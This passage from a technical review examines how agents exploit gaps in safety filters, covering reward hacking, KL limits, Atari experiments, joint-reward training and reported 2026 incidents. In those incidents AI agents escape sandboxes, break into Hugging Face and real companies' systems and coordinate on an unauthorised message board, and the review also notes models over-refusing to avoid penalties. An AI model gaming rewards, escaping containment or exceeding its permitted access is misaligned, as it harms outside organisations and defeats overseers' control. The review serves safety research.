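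(1/p) × D

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D is a KL divergence that grows as the threshold moves further above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the corresponding figure for an arbitrary goal is 0.01, which makes D about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the score needs about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. If p is one in a trillion, it needs about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the true requirement to be prohibitively large, because an outcome in their model is a whole history of observations and any one history is very unlikely. Their main theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. A second version lets groups of outcomes share a value, but the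 paper leaves more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

The theorem also covers only scores for outcomes, whereas many filters evaluate actions. A filter may need far less information than such a score to prevent a catastrophe, because it can err towards blocking without a detailed description of what people want. For example, a filter that blocks everything needs almost no information. The theorem is therefore a better guide to the risk from an outcome-based reward with no filter than to the size of a filter's gap.

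### Heavy tails and limits on KL

Developers often penalise or cap a policy's KL divergence from its starting point, in the hope that a policy that stays close won't exploit the reward model's errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that this can fail if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential as their size increases.

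The measured reward is the true value plus an error. If the measured reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average reward by any amount with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy. To do this, it behaves like the starting policy nearly all the time and very occasionally chooses an answer with an enormous score. For example, choosing answers that score above t with probability 10/t adds roughly 10 or more to the policy's average score. The table compares the KL divergence this requires under two invented distributions.

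| Score threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL if the starting chance is 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if the starting chance is e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10 |

Under the heavy tail, the number of nats needed for the same gain falls close to zero as the threshold rises, while under the light tail it stays at about 10. If the high scores come entirely from errors and the true values are light-tailed, the policy ends up no better than the one it started from. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but think ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to reach other policies.

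If the errors and true values are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty instead raises the average true value without limit.

The independence of errors from true value matters a great deal. In one counterexample, errors are light-tailed and average zero, but occur only on answers of middling quality. The highest scores then come from middling answers with large errors, and the true value returns to average as selection gets stricter. A filter could have a similar weakness if it checked obviously dangerous commands well and routine-looking ones badly.

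Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 answers from a language model looked light-tailed, as did most of the results for random text. They then searched for text with unusually high scores and found nothing extreme enough to defeat a KL limit, though they covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Gao and colleagues had still seen gold scores fall, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true quality depend on each other in practice.

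Other researchers have studied tails without assuming a particular training method. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the tail of the error helps determine whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. When both follow bell curves and the goal has the larger variance, selecting for the measure still raises the goal without limit. They also constructed a heavy-tailed example in which selecting for the measure drives the goal to its minimum. In that example a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine how serious the problem is.

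The heavy-tail result matters less for a pass-or-block filter, because many primary rewards have an upper limit, such as all tests passing, and a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. But a cap on KL divergence still allows rare unsafe actions. Raising the chance of an action from one in a million to 1% adds only 0.08 nats of KL divergence, far less than the 1.4 nats from choosing the best of 10 samples.

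A KL penalty gives more protection if the reward is bounded. The policy that maximises the reward minus a weight w times the KL divergence chooses actions in proportion to

π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/w).

Suppose an unsafe action in the gap starts with a probability of one in a million and scores one point more than the safe action the agent otherwise takes. With w = 0.1, the unsafe action's odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the agent chooses it 2.2% of the time. With w = 0.05, the factor is e²⁰ and the agent chooses it 99.8% of the time. A fixed penalty can therefore keep an exploit rare if it starts out rare enough, but halving the penalty may make the same exploit routine.

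### When the risk stops growing

Search adds no risk if the filter has no gap, because q is then zero. A filter with a gap can still limit the harm if its error is bounded for every action. Suppose a filter blocks any action with an estimated risk above 5%, and its estimates are never more than two percentage points too low. Then no action it allows can have a risk above 7%, however long the agent searches. An average error of two points would not guarantee this, because the agent could select the actions with the largest errors.

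Engineers can also limit the search. The chance that n tries find an exploit is at most n × q, so 10 tries with q = 0.001 carry a risk of at most 1%. The limit has to cover everything the agent does, since 1,000 tasks with 10 tries each amount to 10,000 tries. Limiting optimisation also gives up some reward, but it needn't make the agent useless. In a result they call "Goldilocks' Law", Marklund and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, an agent can improve on uninformed behaviour by optimising, weakly enough, some objective that contains very little information about what people want.

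If engineers want the agent to search more without raising the risk, they have to improve the filter at the same rate. If the agent's number of tries doubles every month, the filter's q must halve every month. Gao and colleagues estimated that retraining a proxy reward model k times at equal intervals raises the final gold score by βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same and the distances add up. Retraining a filter helps in this way only if the new examples include actions from the gap.

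Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that people can keep gaining from the robot if they regularly switch its objective to the attributes that currently matter most. This holds if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often people update its objective.

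## Whether stronger agents exploit filters more in practice

In most experiments, agents exploit more loopholes after more reinforcement learning. The evidence on larger models and longer reasoning is mixed, and some of the most capable models exploit less than weaker ones. The clearest test with a fixed safety filter dates from 2017 and used Atari games. Most later studies have no filter and measure how often agents cheat on a flawed reward or test, so they are mainly evidence about premise 4, that an agent finds a loophole that raises its reward when one exists.

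### A learned filter in three Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained agents on three games and defined one outcome in each as a catastrophe. For about the first 4.5 hours, a human watched every frame and blocked any action that was about to cause one. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to copy the human's decisions. The Blocker replaced the human for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. To keep false negatives rare, the researchers chose a cutoff that allowed more false positives. Agents lost reward whenever they proposed an action that the Blocker stopped, but not when it missed a catastrophic action.

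| Game | Catastrophe | Did causing it raise the score? | Catastrophes behind the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | the paddle nears the bottom of the screen | no sign of it | none |
| Space Invaders | the player shoots its own barriers | no sign of it | none |
| Road Runner | the player dies on Level 1 | yes | 0.002 per frame, then 0.0001 with corrected labels |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Blocker prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders. In Pong, it even stopped an agent previously trained on a version of the game that rewarded entering the forbidden zone.

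In Road Runner, the player is a bird that runs from a coyote. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1, where it scores more than on the harder Level 2. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after about 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably missed this because the position looks unlike most others in the game. The death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. A few earlier spikes in the death rate were probably ordinary mistakes, since the reward fell during them.

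Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the labels of the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. The death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Without oversight, it was 0.005.

The games differed in two ways. Deaths in Road Runner are more varied than a paddle in the wrong place, so the Blocker was more likely to have a gap. Road Runner was also the only game in which the catastrophe clearly increased the agent's reward, so premise 2 was probably false in the other two. The catastrophe-seeking agent suggests that a Blocker can have no gaps if the catastrophe is simple enough, whatever the agent's goal. But that agent learned to seek catastrophes before the Blocker was introduced. An agent that earned reward each time it got past the Blocker would be a harder test.

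Repairs may also take longer as agents improve. In Pong, the human needed to label only about 120 attempted catastrophes. The untrained agent attempted one in every 166 observations, so collecting 120 took a little over four hours at 0.8 seconds per observation. An agent that had already learned to avoid the zone would attempt one in about every 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 would take 110 days.

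More training didn't make the Blocker unnecessary either. When Saunders and colleagues penalised catastrophes without blocking them, agents kept causing them at a low rate in all three games. The Pong agent repeatedly forgot the penalty for entering the zone and had to enter it again to relearn this.

### More reinforcement learning

Researchers can compare similar language models that have had different amounts of reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 language models multi-step data and programming tasks that they could complete honestly or by a shortcut. One task was to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 instead found a file of the grader's notes in a neighbouring folder and copied the answers in two steps.

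Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, have the same architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of its attempts (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four families of tasks. It completed 81% of tasks and V3 completed 78%, so the difference in ability seems too small to explain why R1-Zero took shortcuts so much more often.

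The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero also wasn't trained on example answers, as V3 was, and that training may have taught V3 to work honestly. Thaman therefore describes the result as strong evidence of an association.

Measurements of the same model before and after reinforcement learning avoid this problem. *Countdown-Code* trained models on the arithmetic puzzles with rewritable test files, then tested whether they also hacked HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Qwen3-8B's hacking rate was 3% after training on examples and 17% after reinforcement learning. Two other models rose from 3% to 38% and from 4% to 41%, but those increases combine the effects of both training stages.

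Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found a similar change in small grid worlds described in text. Each world gives the agent a visible reward, while a hidden score also counts safety or the task's real purpose. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward alone. Before training, all four played badly and showed no comparable gap between the two measures. After training, the visible reward was well above the hidden score in both worlds where the two could differ.

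### Larger models

Early evidence suggested that performance on the intended task could drop quite suddenly as models got larger. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings and varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In one setting, the agent controlled a car joining a highway and was supposed to shorten commutes, but its reward measured the average speed of traffic. Smaller networks merged the car into the traffic. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp, so the cars on the highway, which outnumbered it, never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but the average commute got longer because the stopped car's passengers were stuck.

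Pan and colleagues call such an abrupt change in behaviour a phase transition. Engineers who test a filter with a weaker agent may therefore see no warning that a stronger agent will behave differently.

Larger networks didn't always do harm, though. True reward fell for five of the nine flawed rewards, with a phase transition in four of those five. In one of the other four, agents earned reward for surviving in an Atari game while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks flew better and also scored higher in the game.

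The researchers also tested other kinds of capability. Giving the agent more precise control of its cars lowered the true reward while the flawed reward stayed about the same. In a pandemic simulation, better information about infections lowered the true reward slightly. Longer training on another Atari reward first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

The 2026 grid-world results are more favourable to larger models. In one world, a shortcut crosses a square that carries a penalty. The visible reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always includes it. Two of three training runs with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, while the third stalled. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were about 40 and 25. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as narrower in the larger model,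 though these rounded figures put it at about 15 points for both. The larger model did better on the hidden score while still using the shortcut.

In the second world, a boat race, the agent is meant to complete laps and earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. Models of every size learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest earned about 22 points of visible reward this way, with a hidden score near zero. Completing laps would have earned about 50 on both.

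This exploit came from too little search. A more thorough optimiser would have found that honest laps gave more reward, but the models identified the nearest reward at once and settled for it. In the supervisor's world, the shortcut does give more reward when nobody is watching, so better search wouldn't remove the incentive to take it. Prompting the model to explore in that world only delayed the exploit. There were few training runs, and the researchers had to stop the 14-billion-parameter runs in both worlds before training had levelled off.

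### Longer reasoning and harder tasks

More reasoning reduced exploitation in the same boat race. Çağatan and Zhao ran OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on it without further training. The model tended to exploit the arrows, but its hidden score was higher at high reasoning effort (21.2) than at medium effort (12.7). A version of Qwen3-235B built for long reasoning completed laps and scored 48.4. The ordinary version scored −9.1, and allowing it longer answers didn't help. The two versions were also trained differently, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

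Planning over more steps had the opposite effect in Thaman's tests, which linked tasks into chains of up to seven. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two tasks and rose sharply at five. But the fifth task is also the first with a hidden check, so the agent can't confirm that its honest work will pass. The rise may come more from uncertainty about the result than from the length of the plan.

Thaman also tested the effect of difficulty by making harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits, while leaving the available shortcuts unchanged. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 steps instead of 12, and all 13 models cheated more often. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, although an increase as small as the second could be chance. A filter that works while honest work is easy may therefore fail when the same agent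 moves on to harder jobs, because the best safe option becomes less attractive.

### A boundary that agents broke

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that had no internet access but could send requests to an internal server that supplied software packages. Agents discovered previously unknown flaws in that server, used them to reach the internet, and went looking for answers to their test. The sandbox was a fixed boundary with a gap, though a different mechanism from a classifier, and no human had directed the agents to look for one.

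OpenAI's timeline also includes a patch that failed quickly. Agents first reached the internet in late May, during training. After their activity caused an outage in early July, the security team blocked one known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, the same day the timeline lists the rebuild as complete.

Several conditions favoured a long search. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board they had created. An agent stuck on one of these tasks had no known honest way to earn the reward. The agents most responsible were also running at very high reasoning effort. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate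 sandboxes were involved over a week. One agent's discovery could help all the others, so they needed far fewer attempts than the same number of isolated agents would have.

Training may have contributed too. OpenAI found that, during a training run that fed into the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and that the training reinforced this behaviour. The argument about fixed filters predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from one company's analysis of one run.

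However, the agents didn't maximise their actual reward. Most had already found the correct answer by cheating, but believed that the grader would also check how they got it. They continued the attack for days to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the grader didn't make. A few agents refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

### Boundaries that were already open

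Anthropic's incidents involved a different failure, a configuration error that connected Claude models to the internet during tests although their instructions said they had no access. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which the models had entered real organisations' systems. The company later found a fourth. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner.

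These models didn't have to defeat a boundary to reach the internet, so the incidents are weak evidence of how well a strong agent finds gaps. They are better evidence of what such an agent does when a gap is already open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which no boundary failed, because the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access when the model took unauthorised actions during a test.

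Persistence still contributed. Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions attacking its intended, fictional target before it turned to a real company with nearly the same name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to give up, but a second configuration error prevented it from stopping, and it eventually broke into an outside system.

### Other explanations for the incidents

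Missing safeguards explain part of what happened at both companies. OpenAI ran its test without the instructions and controls it uses in its public products. It later found that adding the standard ChatGPT instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its monitors of the models' reasoning were also off, and OpenAI estimates that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

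The Claude models also ran without their usual cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic later applied the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode to three of the transcripts. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of an unreleased research model's. The last figure may be low because the classifier is instructed to permit ordinary hacking exercises, which the research model's transcript closely resembled.

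Researchers also restarted the models from the points where the classifier would have blocked them. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action and was blocked again. These reruns were limited, but they suggest that two strong agents can respond very differently to the same filter.

In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. This replaced its July interpretation that the incidents were closer to operational failures, in which the models honestly misunderstood where they were. It had based that interpretation on how the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it more obvious that the systems were real, the model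 still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real but assumed it had permission. In reruns from selected points, it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. A notice on the site prohibiting access reduced this to 23%, and a direct message from the operator reduced it to zero. An agent that ranked actions by task reward alone would have had no reason to obey the notice or the operator's message.

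Greater capability can explain how agents got out but not why they tried. Epoch AI, a research group, argued after OpenAI's disclosure that existing tests had led experts to expect models capable of such an attack. In *The Off-Support Barrier*, Watanabe (2026) thinks earlier models stayed inside their boundaries only because they couldn't leave. If so, their limited capability was hiding the problem, and any model trained the same way should show it once it is capable enough.

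An experiment at Anthropic supports the claim about training. Researchers built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face and made the exploits easy, so that it tested willingness more than skill. None of eight production models carried out the attack. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to reward hack carried it out in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 never did.

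### Capable models that exploit less

If capability alone drove exploitation, the newest and strongest models should exploit the most. Anthropic tested eight models in two simulations based on the incidents. In one, a model could complete a hacking exercise only by going beyond the permitted targets. In the other, it could complete a coding task only by going outside a sandbox.

| Claude model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
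|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 was the most capable model in Anthropic's comparisons, yet it never tried to leave the sandbox and was much less harmful than Mythos 5 in the exercise. Anthropic suspects that removing exploitable tasks from training helped, but hasn't confirmed the cause. The newest models took severely harmful actions only when they correctly stated that the environment was fake. The rates of such actions could be higher or lower in a real environment.

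The shortcut tests also give little evidence that cheating simply rises with ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest completion rate of the 13 models, 88.5%, and took no shortcuts on the standard versions of the tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9% and cheated 11.8% of the time. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and cheating, calculated from Thaman's figures, is only about 0.26, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. Within each of the four companies' ranges, though, the models that relied more heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning cheated more.

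*EvilGenie* (2025), a test of cheating on programming problems, found that among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less. This trend may be misleading, because the problems stayed the same while the models improved. A model that can solve a problem has little need to cheat on it, and its cheating may move to problems it can't solve. The increases on Thaman's harder tasks fit that explanation. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested still tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, at rates of 8% to 14%, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

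Figures from different studies can't be combined into a single trend because they measure different behaviour on different tasks. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies and avoided numerical comparisons between papers whose methods differed in these ways. Commercial models are also hard to compare because a newer model usually differs from its predecessor in size, data, reinforcement learning and safety training at once. The Road Runner result avoids this problem because the agent changed only through further training while its filter stayed the same. None of the later studies repeats that design with a language model at several sizes.

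How well the test environment is protected can matter more than the choice of model. When Thaman protected the grading files, restricted what agents could read and checked each step, the average rate of cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Agents completed about as many tasks as before (82.8%, down from 83.2%). These changes blocked the shortcuts that current models use, and Thaman expects more capable models to find subtler ones.

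## Training the agent on task and safety together

Engineers can also try to give the agent a reason to prefer safe actions. They train it on a *joint reward*, which combines the primary reward with a safety term, so an unsafe action that gets past the filter may still score worse than a safe one. This makes premise 1 false. "Joint reward" is a descriptive name for a family of methods. The simplest is a weighted sum:

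joint reward = r(a) − λ × c(a).

Here c(a) is the *safety signal*, a measurement such as a classifier's score, a rule check or a person's report. In the simplest case, c(a) is 1 if the action is flagged and 0 if it isn't. The penalty for a flag is λ.

### How large the penalty must be

In the delivery example, plan B (the unmarked lane) earns 9.5 and plan C (the long way round) earns 7. Suppose the safety signal flags B with probability d and, by mistake, flags C with probability f. On average, B then earns 9.5 − λd and C earns 7 − λf, so the agent prefers C when

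λ(d − f) > 2.5.

If d = 0.5 and f = 0.05, any penalty above about 5.6 is enough. If the signal flags the lane only one time in ten (d = 0.1) and f is unchanged, the penalty has to exceed 50. If d equals f, no penalty works, because both plans lose the same amount. If d is below f, a larger penalty makes the lane more attractive.

| Plan | Chance of a flag | No penalty | λ = 6 | λ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
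| C: long way round | 0.05 | 7 | 6.7 | 4 |
| B: lane, good signal | 0.5 | 9.5 | 6.5 | −20.5 |
| B: lane, weak signal | 0.1 | 9.5 | 8.9 | 3.5 |
| B: lane, useless signal | 0.05 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 6.5 |

A large penalty can also make the agent stop delivering. Suppose the agent can stay at the depot, which earns nothing and never triggers a flag. With f = 0.05, the long way round is worth less than staying put once λ exceeds 140. If the signal flags the lane 6% of the time, the agent prefers the long way round to the lane only when λ is above 250, but it stops delivering at about 158. As λ rises, it therefore goes straight from the unsafe route to no deliveries. Chatbots can similarly avoid penalties by refusing, because a refusal rarely triggers a safety signal.

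The original filter can't supply the signal in this example, because it flags neither plan, so d = f = 0. The signal has to come from something that can recognise the danger, even if it is too slow or expensive to use as a filter. For example, an inspector who watches video of one trip in ten and makes no mistakes gives d = 0.1 and f = 0, so a penalty above 25 is enough. The inspector can't stop a trip in progress, but the penalty makes the lane a bad choice on average. This calculation assumes that the agent can't tell which trips the inspector will watch, and it ignores other ways of evading the signal.

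### Penalties for the filter's corrections

If a filter is already running during training, its corrections provide a ready-made signal. With the deduction that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used, their drone's reward was

r − α × ‖proposed command − corrected command‖²,

where α is the weight of the penalty. A large correction therefore cost more than a small one. They credit earlier studies with this penalty, and with a simpler version that deducts a fixed amount whenever the filter steps in.

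Each controller was trained five times in simulation to fly a figure of eight. The return, which has a maximum of 250, measures how closely the drone followed the course and excludes the penalties.

| Training | Return with the filter on | Return with the filter off | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| no filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 |
| no filter, 0.1 off for each broken limit | 210 | 222 | 4.7 |
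| filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 9.4 |
| filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 |
| filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 |
| filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 | 3.0 |

A moderate weight gave the best flying with the filter on, and a weight of 100 made the drone fly more smoothly but less accurately. Controllers trained with a small weight depended on the filter and flew very badly without it. A weight of 10 mostly removed that dependence, although results varied a lot between runs.

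Every controller broke the limits on the drone's position when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the filter off, though larger penalties reduced the number of violations. The limits were 5% smaller than the course, so following the course exactly meant breaking them. In tests with a real drone, the best filter-trained controller got a return of 316 out of 375, and a controller trained without the filter, but with a penalty for broken limits, got 312. The filter's main advantage was safety during training, where it cut the share of steps that broke a limit from at least 67% to 0.2% in simulation.

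A correction penalty does not directly discourage unsafe actions that the filter passes unchanged, because the correction is zero and the agent keeps its full reward. The penalty can still help if the agent learns a more general behaviour from the corrections, such as keeping away from walls.

A filter can also prevent an agent from learning from a safety term already in its reward. Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, trained a simulated wheeled robot that earned 10 for reaching a goal and lost 10 for hitting an obstacle. With a filter steering it away from the obstacle, the robot learned to reach the goal. When the researchers removed the filter, the robot drove straight through the obstacle, because it had never experienced the loss. In a second version, the robot was penalised for departing from the filter's advice, but the filter never took control. That robot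 learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle.

The version that worked gradually phased out the filter during training. At first the filter strongly influenced each movement near the obstacle, but by the end the robot's own choices alone determined how it moved. The robot first learned to reach the goal and later, as its own mistakes began to reduce its reward, to avoid the obstacle. This method requires the agent to have some accidents, which is acceptable in a simulation but may not be with a real machine.

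### Adjusting the penalty during training

Engineers can avoid choosing λ by choosing how much harm they will tolerate. In *constrained* training, the agent maximises its average primary reward, J_r, while its average safety cost, J_c, stays at or below a limit b. The usual method looks for the solution to

min over λ ≥ 0 of the max over policies of [J_r − λ(J_c − b)].

Training alternates between two steps. The first improves the policy while λ stays fixed. The second raises λ if the average cost is above the limit and lowers it, but never below zero, if the average cost is below the limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a version with several safety limits, each with its own λ.

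In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this method to language models trained on human feedback. They asked people to compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and to label each answer as safe or unsafe. They used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, which was trained to score harmful answers above zero. Over three rounds of training, with new attack prompts added in the second and third, the share of answers to test prompts that human judges rated harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also preferred the trained model's answers for helpfulness.

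The researchers compared the adjustable λ with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. The two lowest weights favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the adjustable λ. Training was much less effective at reducing harm when they replaced their cost model with the raw scores of a safety classifier.

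Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they required it only on average. Nine answers with a cost of −1 can then offset one with a cost of 9.

The delivery agent can use the same slack. Suppose the operator allows flags on at most 10% of trips, and the signal flags half of the trips through the lane and 5% of the trips the long way round. The best policy within the limit takes the lane on one trip in nine, for a flag rate of exactly 10%. Training pushes λ towards 5.6, the value at which the two routes are equally attractive. If the signal flags only 10% of the trips through the lane, the agent can take the lane every time and still meet the limit. With a constraint, the operator therefore has to choose the limit b instead of λ, and the right b depends on how often the signal misses.

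*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this constrained problem as its standard one for language models, but several later methods change the constraint. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO reaches a similar goal by supervised learning. That paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model writes. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. For robots, *SafeDojo* (2026) averages the cost over only the riskiest steps of each attempt, so a long stretch of safe movement can't average out a collision.

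Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, replace the sum with a minimum. When the discount factor is close to 1, the value of an action in their method is approximately

min{task reward now + joint value of the next state, safety value of the action}.

As with the safety values behind sound filters, a negative value means that failure lies ahead, in this case for the policy being trained. A high task reward can't make up for it. If the lane had a safety value of −10, it would be worth −10 to the agent whether its task reward was 9.5 or 9,500. Rao and colleagues show that, once training converges, the policy gets the highest task reward it can while staying safe at all times, not only on average. With neural networks estimating both values, their simulated robots had close to zero violations in tests. The method still needs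 an accurate measure of the distance to failure in each state, which the map in the delivery example doesn't provide.

### Keeping answers away from the filter's cutoff

Training a language model to get its answers past a filter is another kind of joint reward, and it may make the filter less reliable. Ball and Haupt argue that this training pushes answers close to the filter's cutoff, because an answer that just passes gets the same reward as one that passes easily. There, small errors in the filter's score cause both false positives and false negatives. They don't measure whether answers actually cluster near the cutoff.

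Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards answers for being far from the cutoff. If u is a helpfulness score and t is the filter's estimate of how unsafe the answer is, from 0 to 1, the reward is

u + |t − 0.5|.

They treat the model and filter as one system. If the cutoff is in the right place, showing an answer that scores exactly 0.5 is as good as refusing it. Answers become better to show as their scores fall below the cutoff and better to refuse as their scores rise above it, so the system does worst at the cutoff.

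They trained four models with this reward and also with the boundary term alone. GPT-4.1 scored the helpfulness and harmfulness of the results after filtering, with higher scores meaning more helpful or more harmful.

| Model | Helpfulness: before | Full reward | Boundary term only | Harmfulness: before | Full reward | Boundary term only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 1.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
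| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

With the full reward, harmfulness fell for all four models and helpfulness barely changed for the three larger ones. With the boundary term alone, the smallest model learned to refuse nearly everything, and its helpfulness on harmless requests fell from 3.14 to 1.24. Refusing was an easy way to satisfy the safety term, as staying at the depot was for the delivery agent. The larger models didn't learn to refuse this broadly, but training Qwen2.5-7B against either of two smaller classifiers made it much less helpful.

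These comparisons are with the models before training, so they don't show that Boundary Guidance is better than training a model to avoid the filter, the method the paper criticises. Each figure also comes from a single training run, with answers of at most 96 tokens (roughly 70 words).

Boundary Guidance depends on the filter staying in place. An answer with t = 0.98 earns the same bonus as one with t = 0.02, so the model can earn reward by writing something so harmful that the filter is sure to block it. Without the filter, users would see that answer. In one variant of the reward, when a classifier judged a request unsafe, answers with higher unsafety scores earned more, on the assumption that the filter would catch them. After this training, harmfulness rose in three of the four models even with the filter on, because the filter missed some of the more explicit answers.

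The method also can't correct the classifier's confident mistakes. If the classifier gives a harmful answer a score of 0.02, that answer is in the gap and receives almost the full bonus. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that training might make such answers more common.

### Training on a rule checker's verdicts

A rule checker gives a more predictable signal than a classifier. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) used one to train agents on simulated banking, travel and office tasks. The agents read messages and web pages, some of which contain planted instructions, such as an order to send money to a stranger. The rule checker, called a gate, is built from a written security policy and checks each action. For example, it blocks a payment unless the user named the recipient or the recipient is already in the account's history.

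The joint reward is

u − λv,

where u is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and v is the number of actions the gate would deny. Yu didn't maximise this directly. The agent made several attempts at each task, and training then taught it to prefer attempts that succeeded without a violation to attempts that contained one. Yu cut each bad attempt off at the denied action, so the agent could learn which step was wrong.

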